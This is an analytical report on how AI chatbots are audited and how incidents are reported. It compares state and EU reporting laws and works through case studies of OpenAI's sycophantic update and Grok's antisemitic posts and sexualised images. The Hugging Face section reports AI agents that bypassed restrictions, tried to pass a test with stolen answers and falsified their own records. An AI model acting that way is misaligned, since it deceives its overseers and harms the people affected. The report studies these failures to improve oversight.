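New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same four kinds. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed the final version of the New York law in March and that a new state office can make rules under it. The office opened its portal for developers on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

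| Rule | Who reports | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider of the system | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of rights |
| AI Act's Code of Practice | Signatories whose models have systemic risk | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure |
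| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

When a reporting deadline starts running can matter as much as its length. In December 2025, before the text was final, Berman and Oberfield, in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, described New York's 72 hours as running from the developer's determination that an incident had occurred. Under such a rule, a company that investigates slowly also reports later. California's 15 days run from discovery, so there could be a similar dispute over when a company "discovered" that an event met the definition.

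The first report to California can be very short. According to CounselStack, the law requires the date, why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same four items for New York. Members of the public can also report in both states, and the California Office of Emergency Services links to its portal in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

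Both states exempt the reports from their public records laws, so the public will not see them. California's emergency office may share them with the governor, the legislature and other agencies, though CalMatters (2025) notes that these copies may have trade secrets removed. From 2027, the office must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with details anonymised and combined.

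If the pharmacy chatbot's wrong dose had put one baby in hospital, neither state law would have required a report. Under the EU Code, the developer of the underlying model might have had to report serious harm to the child's health within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. But the parents would probably have complained to the pharmacy, so the developer might never have learned of the harm.

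### California's threshold and the Hugging Face attack

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that the wording of these definitions can determine whether an incident must be reported. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), an article in Mission Local, reports that the law also did not cover the intrusions that Anthropic and Meta disclosed later.

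Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and nobody died or was injured in the attack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, July 2026) examines whether the attack could qualify under the fourth, and divides the definition into three conditions.

One condition was that the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. They had bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but this could also be described as using every available means to solve the task. The deception also had to occur outside a test designed to elicit it. This condition was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, not whether they would deceive it. The hardest condition to meet was that the incident demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought that an attack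 with limited financial damage and no injuries was far from the mass harm described in the law.

Some of the evidence on deception came after Snow spoke. The outside investigation, published 16 days later on 26 August, found that agents had experimented with falsifying their own records. This strengthens the case for the first condition but does not settle the third, and the company would still have had to judge all three before deciding whether it owed the state a report.

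Arnold and Llerena object to this order of events. A report is meant to give officials the information they need to judge how serious an event was, so requiring that judgement first makes little sense. The legislature's own findings support their objection. According to ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature wanted reports to inform authorities promptly about "ongoing and emerging risks". A rule that usually applies only after someone has been injured or killed is poorly suited to finding emerging risks, and officials would probably learn of 50 deaths even without a required report.

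There is a reasonable case for a reporting threshold. The emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. If companies reported every failed login and every agent that cheated on a test, a small office could overlook the important cases. Singer, Bateman and colleagues say the state still has to decide how to sort incident information, and they also want to ensure that the government receives enough of it.

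A short report takes little work, so the threshold for one could be much lower than for a full investigation. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards. They would let companies send a brief notice first and a fuller account after dealing with the emergency. Less urgent cases could go into periodic reports. They also want agencies to be able to adjust the categories and investigate, because a date and a brief summary would not show how hard the agents' test environment was to escape or whether the company had seen earlier warnings.

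They also warn that if a company has to report only what its own risk assessments uncover, and no rule sets a minimum standard for those assessments, it can avoid reporting by looking less carefully.

The attack became public because Hugging Face disclosed the breach and OpenAI then admitted that its models were responsible. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). An event below the reporting threshold can still have legal consequences. Attorney General Rob Bonta was able to sue OpenAI over the attack in November because he knew about it (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

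On 18 November, California published recommendations for changing its AI safety laws. The summary in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the state should "expand safety incident reporting" but gives no new definition, threshold or deadline. It is more specific about other powers, such as ordering the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. The recommendations need legislation to take effect. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on it after taking office in January. The most important detail for reporting would be whether an event like the Hugging Face attack, which injured no one, would count as a reportable incident.

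### Why a count is not a rate

Even a law with a low reporting threshold would produce only a count of reported harms. Working out how often a chatbot harms people also requires knowing how many harms went unreported and how many conversations took place.

Suppose a regulator receives 50 reports of harm from a chatbot in one year and 100 in the next. The number of reports is the number of conversations, times the share that cause harm, times the share of harms that someone reports. A rise in any of these three could therefore explain the increase.

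| | Conversations | Harms per million | Total harms | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 100 | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Second year, if use quadruples | 40 million | 50 | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Second year, if use doubles and the press takes an interest | 20 million | 50 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Second year, if the chatbot gets worse | 10 million | 200 | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |

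In two of the three cases, the chatbot has become half as likely to cause harm in each conversation, yet reports have doubled. The regulator sees only the number of reports, shown in the last column. The cases also call for different responses. When use quadruples, twice as many people are harmed even though each conversation is safer, so a regulator concerned with public health would still have reason to act.

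In December 2025, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had sent 75,027 reports to the US clearing house for suspected child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2025, about 79 times the 947 it sent in the first half of 2024. OpenAI attributed the increase to more staff and systems for reviewing reports, more products that accept images, and a growing number of users. Actual abuse may also have increased, but the count cannot show by how much. A company that looked less carefully would have sent fewer reports and appeared safer.

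### Lessons from drug side effects

Medicines regulators have worked with incomplete reports for decades. After the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Britain started its Yellow Card scheme in 1964 so that doctors could report suspected side effects. Most side effects still go unreported. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) and found a median under-reporting rate of 94 per cent.

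Scaling up the number of reports to correct for under-reporting gives a very uncertain estimate of total harms. If 6 per cent of harms are reported, 50 reports represent about 830 harms. But the middle half of the studies had under-reporting rates from 82 to 98 per cent, so the same 50 reports could represent about 280 to 2,500 harms. Also, nobody has shown that chatbot users report harm at the same rate as doctors report side effects.

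Regulators can still find useful signals by comparing reports with one another. For each drug, they calculate what share of its reports mention a particular side effect and divide this by the same share for all other drugs. The result is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

For a chatbot, a could be the number of reports about children's doses and b the number about anything else, with c and d the same counts for all other chatbots. Suppose 30 of 200 reports about the pharmacy's chatbot concern children's doses, compared with 150 of 5,000 reports about other chatbots. The shares are 15 and 3 per cent, so the ratio is 5. In 2001, Stephen Evans and colleagues proposed treating a ratio of at least 2 as a signal worth investigating if there were three or more cases and a test ruled out chance.

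The calculation doesn't need the number of conversations. If customers of both kinds of chatbot report only one in 20 harms of each kind, the underreporting cancels out. The method can therefore show that something is unusual about one product, but not how many people it harms.

A chatbot may also have a high ratio without giving worse advice than others. Customers ask a pharmacy chatbot about medicines far more often than they ask other chatbots, so other pharmacy chatbots would be a fairer comparison. A news story about one baby could also prompt many parents to report old cases. Unrelated complaints can hide a problem by lowering the ratio. If 800 customers complained about a broken login page, the 30 reports about doses would fall to 3 per cent of the total and the ratio would drop to 1, although the chatbot's advice had not changed.

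An assessor who finds a signal should check it against other evidence, for example by reading the logs or sending the chatbot several hundred questions about children's doses. Reports about chatbots are usually harder to compare than reports about medicines, because the product may have changed several times between the first report and the last. Comparison would be much easier if products displayed a version number that changed whenever the provider altered the model, the system prompt or the filters.

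### The proposal for transparency reports

AI companies already hold the missing figures for total use. In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed that these companies publish regular reports on use and harm, as social media companies do. For every category of harmful output, a company would explain how it defines and detects the harm and state how often it occurred. It would also describe its safeguards and enforcement and analyze how well they work.

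Narayanan and Kapoor wanted the reports to cover three types of harm. In the first, users misuse a tool to hurt others, for instance by making sexual images of someone without consent. In the second, users rely on wrong advice about medicine, law or money. In the third, the tool produces harmful output that nobody asked for, as when the app Lensa produced nude images from women's ordinary selfies. Complaints are likely to miss much of the second type, because users may never find out that the advice was wrong.

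A company could estimate how often its tool gives dangerous replies about medicines by checking a random sample of conversations instead of all of them. Suppose it samples 100,000 conversations and software identifies 2,000 that concern medicines. Pharmacists could read those 2,000 and count the dangerous replies. If they found 100, the estimated rate would be one in 1,000 conversations, with a margin of error of about 20 per cent either way. This assumes that the software finds every relevant conversation, which the company could check by having people read some of the remaining 98,000. A harm that occurs once in a million conversations would probably not appear in the sample.

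Companies may object that reporting requires paying experts, exposes them to lawsuits and gives competitors valuable usage data. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies already employ people to label outputs, and that the purpose of reporting is to expose poor performance. They accept that reporting is infeasible for models that people run on their own computers, and would place the duty on companies that host such models for others. The objection about lawsuits is probably the hardest to answer with a voluntary scheme, because a company that reported harm would give its critics evidence that its rivals could withhold. A legal duty on all companies to report would remove that disadvantage.

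### What companies have published since

Companies have published parts of what Narayanan and Kapoor asked for. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Harvard classified a large sample of consumer conversations by subject and purpose. Anthropic has published similar studies of Claude. These studies help an auditor choose realistic questions but do not show how many answers were wrong. Both companies also publish accounts of misuse they have stopped, which include only the cases they detected.

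OpenAI came closer to reporting harm in October 2025, with *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations*. It estimated that 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05 per cent of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

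Press reports could not have produced such figures, but the figures measure how many people in distress use ChatGPT, not how many it harms. Some of the 1.2 million may have received help they would not have sought elsewhere. Estimating harm would also require knowing how often ChatGPT replied badly and what happened to the users afterwards.

OpenAI gave partial information about the replies. On a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, its new model behaved as the company wanted 91 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the previous one. OpenAI also estimated that the share of replies falling short in real traffic had dropped by 65 per cent, but it did not give the share itself. A drop from 10 to 3.5 per cent and one from 1 to 0.35 per cent are both reductions of 65 per cent, but the first leaves ten times as many bad replies.

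OpenAI also chose the definitions and made the measurements itself. It warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that its estimates could change considerably as its methods improved. Clinicians who judged whether replies were acceptable agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. A single publication cannot show a trend. If OpenAI published these figures every quarter with the same definitions, readers could see whether the rates were falling, even if they doubted the exact values.

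### Researchers' access to usage data in the EU

Outside researchers could check such figures if they had the underlying data. The AI Act lets authorities demand information from developers but gives independent researchers no general right to it.

The EU's Digital Services Act does create such a right for the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated. Since 29 October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator for non-public data from these services, and the regulator decides whether the request is justified. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to public health or elections, or the measures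 taken against them. A company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a security risk, but must suggest an alternative.

The EU's Digital Services Act covers chatbots unevenly because it was not written for them. The European Commission designated Google Search and Microsoft's Bing under the Act in 2023, and in 2024 it used the Act to demand information about Bing's generative AI features. A researcher could therefore reasonably ask Google how often its AI summaries appear above searches about children's medicines and how many users report them as wrong. OpenAI stated in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold for designation. But researchers have a right to request data only after a service is designated, and a designation limited to search might still leave out conversations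 in which people ask for advice without searching the web.

Researchers can also study any chatbot through conversations donated by its users, though this is slower. EU data protection law lets people request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, including their conversations, and they can give this copy to researchers. Donated conversations contain the actual wording of questions and replies, which public incident collections usually lack. But people who volunteer may differ from other users, and someone who asked a chatbot about suicide may be especially unwilling to share the conversation.

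## The three kinds of audit compared on the same failures

People can complain about a chatbot's bad reply only after someone has received it. An auditor can read a specification or send test questions earlier, but may not think of the question that would produce that reply.

| | Documentation audit | Behavioural audit | Incident-based audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Specifications, test reports and change logs, many of them confidential | Access to the product or model, test questions and a rule for marking | Dated reports with enough detail to check, ideally with the company's logs |
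| When it can act | Before release and after each change | Before release if the developer allows it, otherwise from launch day | After a harm or near miss |
| What it can find | Missing tests, broken promises and unreviewed changes | Failures common enough to appear in the tests | Harms that nobody thought to test for |
| What it misses | Faults that nobody recorded, and differences between the records and the product | Rare failures, and failures on untried kinds of input | Harms that people do not notice or report |
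| How a company could game it | Make vague promises or leave out bad results | Train on the test questions or supply a safer version for testing | Make reporting difficult or avoid looking for harm |

Companies or regulators have described three chatbot failures from 2025 and early 2026 in enough detail to compare the three kinds of audit on real cases. We can still only infer what each kind of audit would have found.

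### OpenAI's over-flattering update

The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the chatbot fuelled users' anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes to GPT-4o that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to reward the model during training. OpenAI initially judged that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

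Before launching the update, OpenAI ran its usual tests, and the results generally looked good. A small group of users tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged it, but none of the launch tests measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction than to the experts' impressions. It did not announce the update prominently, and later admitted that its release notes contained too little information.

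The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the update for up to five days. By OpenAI's count, 500 million people used the product each week.

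A documentation audit could probably have found the gap before launch. An auditor who compared the Model Spec with the list of launch tests would have seen a rule against sycophancy and no test for it. The Model Spec was public, but the list was apparently internal, so an outsider would have needed OpenAI's cooperation. The missing test would have given the auditor a reason to check for sycophancy, but it would not have shown whether this update had made the problem worse.

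A behavioural audit could have shown that. A tester could have described a foolish plan, such as stopping a prescribed medicine, and counted how often the old and new versions praised it. OpenAI called the change noticeable, so a few hundred conversations would probably have been enough to detect it. Outsiders without early access could have made the same comparison on 25 April if they had saved the old version's answers.

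The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the rollback followed complaints from users. However, complaints are an unreliable way to detect sycophancy because many people enjoy being agreed with. Someone whom ChatGPT had praised for a bad decision might well have pressed the thumbs-up button. An auditor who relied on ratings alone could have concluded that the update was an improvement, as OpenAI did from its A/B test.

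### Grok's antisemitic posts

xAI's chatbot Grok has an account on the social network X, where it replies publicly to users who mention it. On 8 July 2025, the account praised Adolf Hitler and made antisemitic comments, according to CBS News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot on X, posts antisemitic comments, later deleted*.

*Groks instructies* reproduces xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company changed some code that feeds into the Grok account, accidentally adding a set of old instructions. xAI experimented to find out which instructions mattered and blamed three, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. In a thread of hateful posts, Grok therefore continued in the same tone.

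xAI says it normally tests a new model on its own and then as part of the account, with the account's system prompt and tools. It does not say in its explanation whether it ran these tests on the 7 July change. Staff noticed the bad replies the next morning and disabled the account's replies at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the change.

Outsiders had some warning because xAI published Grok's system prompt. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend the company added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. By the morning of 8 July, while the account was still replying, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) was describing complaints about the new prompt. But xAI later blamed the lines that the faulty code had added. If xAI is right, an auditor who read only the published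 prompt would have found a plausible cause that was not the main one. The published line was gone by the night of 8 July, according to The Decoder's *Grok praised Hitler and spread anti-Semitic memes following a recent update*, which suggests that xAI did not consider it harmless.

A documentation audit of the public material would therefore have justified watching Grok closely, but would probably have missed the immediate cause. To find it, an auditor would have needed the full text the software sent to the model during those 16 hours.

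A behavioural audit would have had to run during the 16 hours the fault lasted. A test at one random moment each week had about a 10 per cent chance of doing so. A test every Monday afternoon would have missed the fault, which began late on a Monday night and ended on Tuesday. The test set would also have needed to include hostile threads, because the added lines made Grok imitate the posts around it and neutral questions might have received normal answers.

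An earlier incident probably offered the best chance to prevent this failure. In May 2025, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" when Grok gave users off-topic replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. In an incident-based audit of that failure, auditors could have asked who could change Grok's instructions, who tested each change and how staff would notice a mistake. xAI gave different causes for the two failures, but weak control over the instructions may have contributed to both.

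The first explanation of an incident may not be the most useful. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI's owner, Elon Musk, wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". An auditor who closed the record that day would have known that users could manipulate Grok, but not that a change to xAI's code had made this easier.

The posts also led to another fault after the repair. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said that its new model, Grok 4, searched the web when a user asked for its surname and picked up a meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". A test with web search turned off would have missed this. xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*), so outsiders could not check which problems the company had tested for.

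### Grok's sexualised images

On 29 December 2025, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*, X introduced a feature that let users alter photographs by asking Grok in a post. Many people used it to undress women and children in real photographs, and the Grok account posted the results publicly. Use rose sharply two days after the launch, once Musk had shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine.

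Two organisations estimated how many of the images were sexualised. The New York Times used AI models to classify 525,000 of them, and people checked a selection. It estimated conservatively that 41 per cent of the posts, or 1.8 million, showed sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) took a random sample of 20,000 images and classified about 65 per cent as sexualised, which implies just over three million. CCDH's figure is higher partly because it included men and children.

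CCDH's sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the estimate is based on only 101 images, chance alone gives it a margin of error of about 20 per cent either way.

The figures became less accurate as others repeated them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives the figure as "at least" 23,000 images, which turns an estimate into a minimum. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), describes all three million images as non-consensual. CCDH had classified the images by what they showed, and its criteria did not cover consent. Many of the people shown plainly had not agreed, but an auditor who wants a number should use the original count.

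X limited the feature to paying users on 8 or 9 January. On 14 January, 16 days after the launch, it announced that the Grok account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. But Conger and colleagues found that the account still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website. Reuters also found Grok generating sexualised images after users had said that the subjects did not consent, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

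Less is known about what the companies tested before the launch. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that the tool had launched without proper safeguards or enough consideration of harm to privacy, in breach of federal law (*Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes*, 2026). X and xAI told the Office that they disagreed with its conclusions.

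xAI did publish a safety framework dated 31 December, the day that use of the feature surged. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) states that it is difficult to anticipate everything the public might do with a model. That is true in general, but it is a poor excuse in this case. Nobody could have predicted a particular image, whereas websites for making sexual fakes of real people had existed for years, and the same use of Grok was easy to foresee.

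In a documentation audit, the auditor could therefore have acted first, by requesting the risk assessment before the launch and reporting a missing or inadequate one. British and EU law already required X to assess such risks. Vergnolle argues that the EU's rules on systemic risk should have helped prevent the scandal. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) and the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act* show that regulators are still examining whether X met these duties. The Commission's questions include whether X sent it a report on Grok's functions before deploying them. Ofcom opened its case on 12 January, two weeks after the launch, and had issued no provisional findings by mid-October.

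A behavioural audit could probably have exposed the fault within minutes on 29 December, using a photograph of a consenting adult. Testing for such images of children is much harder, because creating them is a crime in many countries, even as part of a test.

Evidence from incidents built up unusually quickly because Grok posted the images in public. Computer Weekly reports that the research group AI Forensics studied images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January and found that 53 per cent showed people in "minimal attire". *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that by 3 January the Grok account had posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards". Outsiders could not have counted images that people made privately in the app.

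The evidence had already been found, but X took about five more days to restrict the feature. Canada's privacy commissioner found that the deepfakes violated privacy law and recommended that the companies suspend the tool until it had proper safeguards. They declined, and the commissioner had no power to force them, as Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* reports.

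### Faults that neither readers nor users notice

Users noticed all three of these failures within days. Two studies from 2026 compared different kinds of evidence about the same system to look for faults that users would not notice.

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) compared companies' existing documents with an expert audit under the EU's AI Act. The study covered a chatbot that gave regulated advice and a tool that wrote marketing copy. A team of lawyers and engineers found eight faults in the chatbot and four in the copywriting tool. The companies' existing documents, which included a model card, flagged none of the 12.

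One fault arose because the chatbot's owner rebuilt its source document collection every week without reassessing the system. Over six weeks, the chatbot's rate of invented information on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2 to 7.1 per cent, and nobody updated the documentation. In another case, staff reviewed only 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 daily replies.

This is weaker evidence against documentation audits than it appears. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that such documents are meant to inform readers, not to enforce rules. Most of the 12 faults also involved a missing check or record, such as bias tests that were never run. An auditor could have found many of these faults by asking for the results and learning there were none. Behavioural tests were still needed to measure the consequences. For instance, 8 per cent of the attacks in one set of 200 made the chatbot give prohibited advice.

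Paul and Nandy are also promoting their own tool, which checks a system against 43 criteria. They report that it reproduced all 12 findings and cut the work on the chatbot from 72 hours to 18. Independent researchers need to repeat the test, because Paul and Nandy built the tool and the result covers only two systems. Their finding about the existing documents does not depend on how well the tool works, although the tool looks more useful if those documents look inadequate.

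In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) had deeper access because they had built the system they audited. Their AI companion, Lita, talked with nine of their colleagues for about a month. It was supposed to remember facts about each user, build a profile of the user's habits, and develop an account of how its conversations had changed it. The last two required the software to detect when a new note repeated an old one, so that repeated observations would gain weight.

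The software compared two notes by splitting them at the spaces and looking for at least three shared words. The notes were in Japanese, which is normally written without spaces, so the software treated each note as one word and never found a match. It never gave extra weight to any of its 402 observations about users' habits and discarded 74 per cent of them, with the most talkative user losing the largest share.

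The users had little sign of this. On average, they rated Lita's understanding of their interests at 50 per cent of the scale and its memory of earlier conversations, which did work, at 67 per cent. But only one of the nine agreed with Lita's claim that its conversations were changing it.

The fault became clear only from the logs and source code. Complaints would probably not have revealed it, and the design documents would have described a function that never ran. Four months before the developers discovered the fault, one of them had checked a written version of Lita's self-description against its stored notes and given it to the users to rate. An honest company could make the same mistake in its published documents.

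The study was small, and because the ratings were anonymous, Ikeda and Ishikawa could not compare each user's ratings with that user's logs. They also did not determine whether Lita understood its users in other ways, since the model still received the surviving notes.

### The arithmetic of combining audits

An assessor who combines the three kinds of audit can find more faults than any one of them would, but only if they do not all miss the same ones. Suppose a system has 100 faults, of which a behavioural audit misses 40, a documentation audit 50 and an incident-based audit 60. If the misses are independent, the documentation audit also misses half of the 40 faults that the behavioural audit missed, which leaves 20. The incident-based audit misses 60 per cent of those, which leaves 12:

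0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12

If the blind spots overlap fully, all three audits miss the same 40 faults. The combination then misses 40 per cent, which is no better than the behavioural audit alone.

The truth is probably somewhere between these figures. Suppose every audit misses 20 of the 100 faults because nobody has thought to look for them, and the misses among the other 80 are independent. The behavioural audit misses 20 of these 80, the documentation audit 30 and the incident-based audit 40. All three miss about four of the 80 (80 × 0.25 × 0.375 × 0.5 = 3.75), so together they miss about 24 per cent of all the faults, twice as many as if all their misses were independent.

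Audits often miss the same problems because they start from the same place. Testers who take their questions from the developer's list of risks will overlook whatever the developer overlooked. OpenAI's launch tests and its A/B test failed to reveal the sycophancy, and more tests of the same kind might have added little. The expert testers, who talked to the model and judged how it felt to them, did notice something.

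The 12 per cent figure leaves out faults that auditors find too late. Only the documentation and behavioural audits can find faults before launch, and if their misses are independent, they leave 20 undetected. The incident-based audit later finds eight of these, but only after each has caused a harm or a near miss.

Two audits can estimate how many faults a system has, including those neither found, by keeping separate lists and comparing them. If one audit finds 60 faults, another finds 50 and 30 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. This calculation assumes that the audits find faults independently. If they share blind spots and 45 faults appear on both lists, the estimate falls to 67 even though the system still has 100. Close agreement between two audits may therefore mean that they missed the same faults.

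Audits can be more effective when one kind of evidence directs the use of another. The New York Times tested Grok's answers before and after dated changes to its published instructions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July 2025, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the political right, although Grok still leaned left on social topics. The reporters knew from the published instructions when to look for a change, and their tests measured how large it was.

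### Who relies on which evidence

Lawmakers rely heavily on documents, as in SB 53 and the AI Act, because officials can examine them before anyone is harmed. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see internal records as well. The main objection is that documents can be wrong even when the people who write them are honest, as Lita's developers discovered. Samra, writing about the Canadian case for the law firm Gowling WLG, advises organisations to be ready to show that their safeguards work in practice, not only on paper.

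Academic researchers and journalists mostly use behavioural tests, which they can often run without a company's help and which others can repeat. Developers also depend on these tests when they decide whether to release a model. The GPT-4o update is a strong argument against relying on them alone, since good results on many tests distracted attention from a test that was missing. OpenAI concluded that its evaluations would not catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot subtler problems.

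Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on records of actual harm, because people use a general-purpose tool in ways that its developer did not plan for. Law enforcement often starts from actual harm too. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that two Democratic state attorneys general sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026 over the design choices behind Grok's images. But incident evidence exists only after someone has been harmed or has narrowly escaped harm. Waiting for it is hard to justify when the danger is as foreseeable as it was with Grok's images. Waiting is easier to accept when neither the developer nor the users have any reason to suspect a fault, as would have been true of Lita's lost notes in a commercial product, but then there may be no incident to record.

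## Who audits, who pays and who checks the auditors

An auditor with good access and sound methods may still write the report the client wants. Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reports bad news can lose the next contract. The outsiders who investigated OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face took no payment, but few auditors could afford to work that way every year.

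### The price of a critical report

Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $500,000 a year from one AI company. It estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing the client after a favourable report and a 50 per cent chance after a critical one. Compared with a favourable report, a critical one therefore costs the firm an average of $200,000 in annual profit, which is 40 per cent of $500,000.

Suppose a regulator repeats a random 5 per cent of audits, and an audit firm caught filing a false report loses $2 million of other business. The expected penalty for a false report is $100,000, so the firm still gains by being lenient. If the regulator repeats 20 per cent of audits, the expected penalty rises to $400,000 and the firm does better by reporting honestly. The regulator could also remove the $200,000 cost by choosing the auditor and paying the fee itself.

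Most auditors also care about their professional standards and reputation. But a false report damages a firm's reputation only if someone discovers that it is false, and outsiders can rarely check an audit that relied on confidential records.

### Random assignment in Gujarat

The best evidence that these incentives matter comes from audits of factory pollution in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required yearly audits of factories with a high potential to pollute. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the state regulator.

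Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Working with the regulator, they randomly placed 233 of 473 factories in a reformed system for two years and left the rest in the old one. In the reformed system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians did "back-checks", later repeating the auditors' measurements at some of the factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

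Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors in the reformed system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard.

Better auditing changed how much the factories polluted as well as what was reported about them. Their emissions fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions.

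Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully in the reformed one. This suggests that the old system's false readings came from its incentives rather than a lack of skill. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks.

An AI regulator could copy some of these changes more easily than others. A technician can measure the same chimney again a few weeks later, but an AI company may have replaced its chatbot by then. A back-checker would need the same version of the product, the same questions and the same marking rule, and should still expect a slightly different result. If the first auditor found six failures in 500 replies, chance could explain why the back-checker found nine, but not 60.

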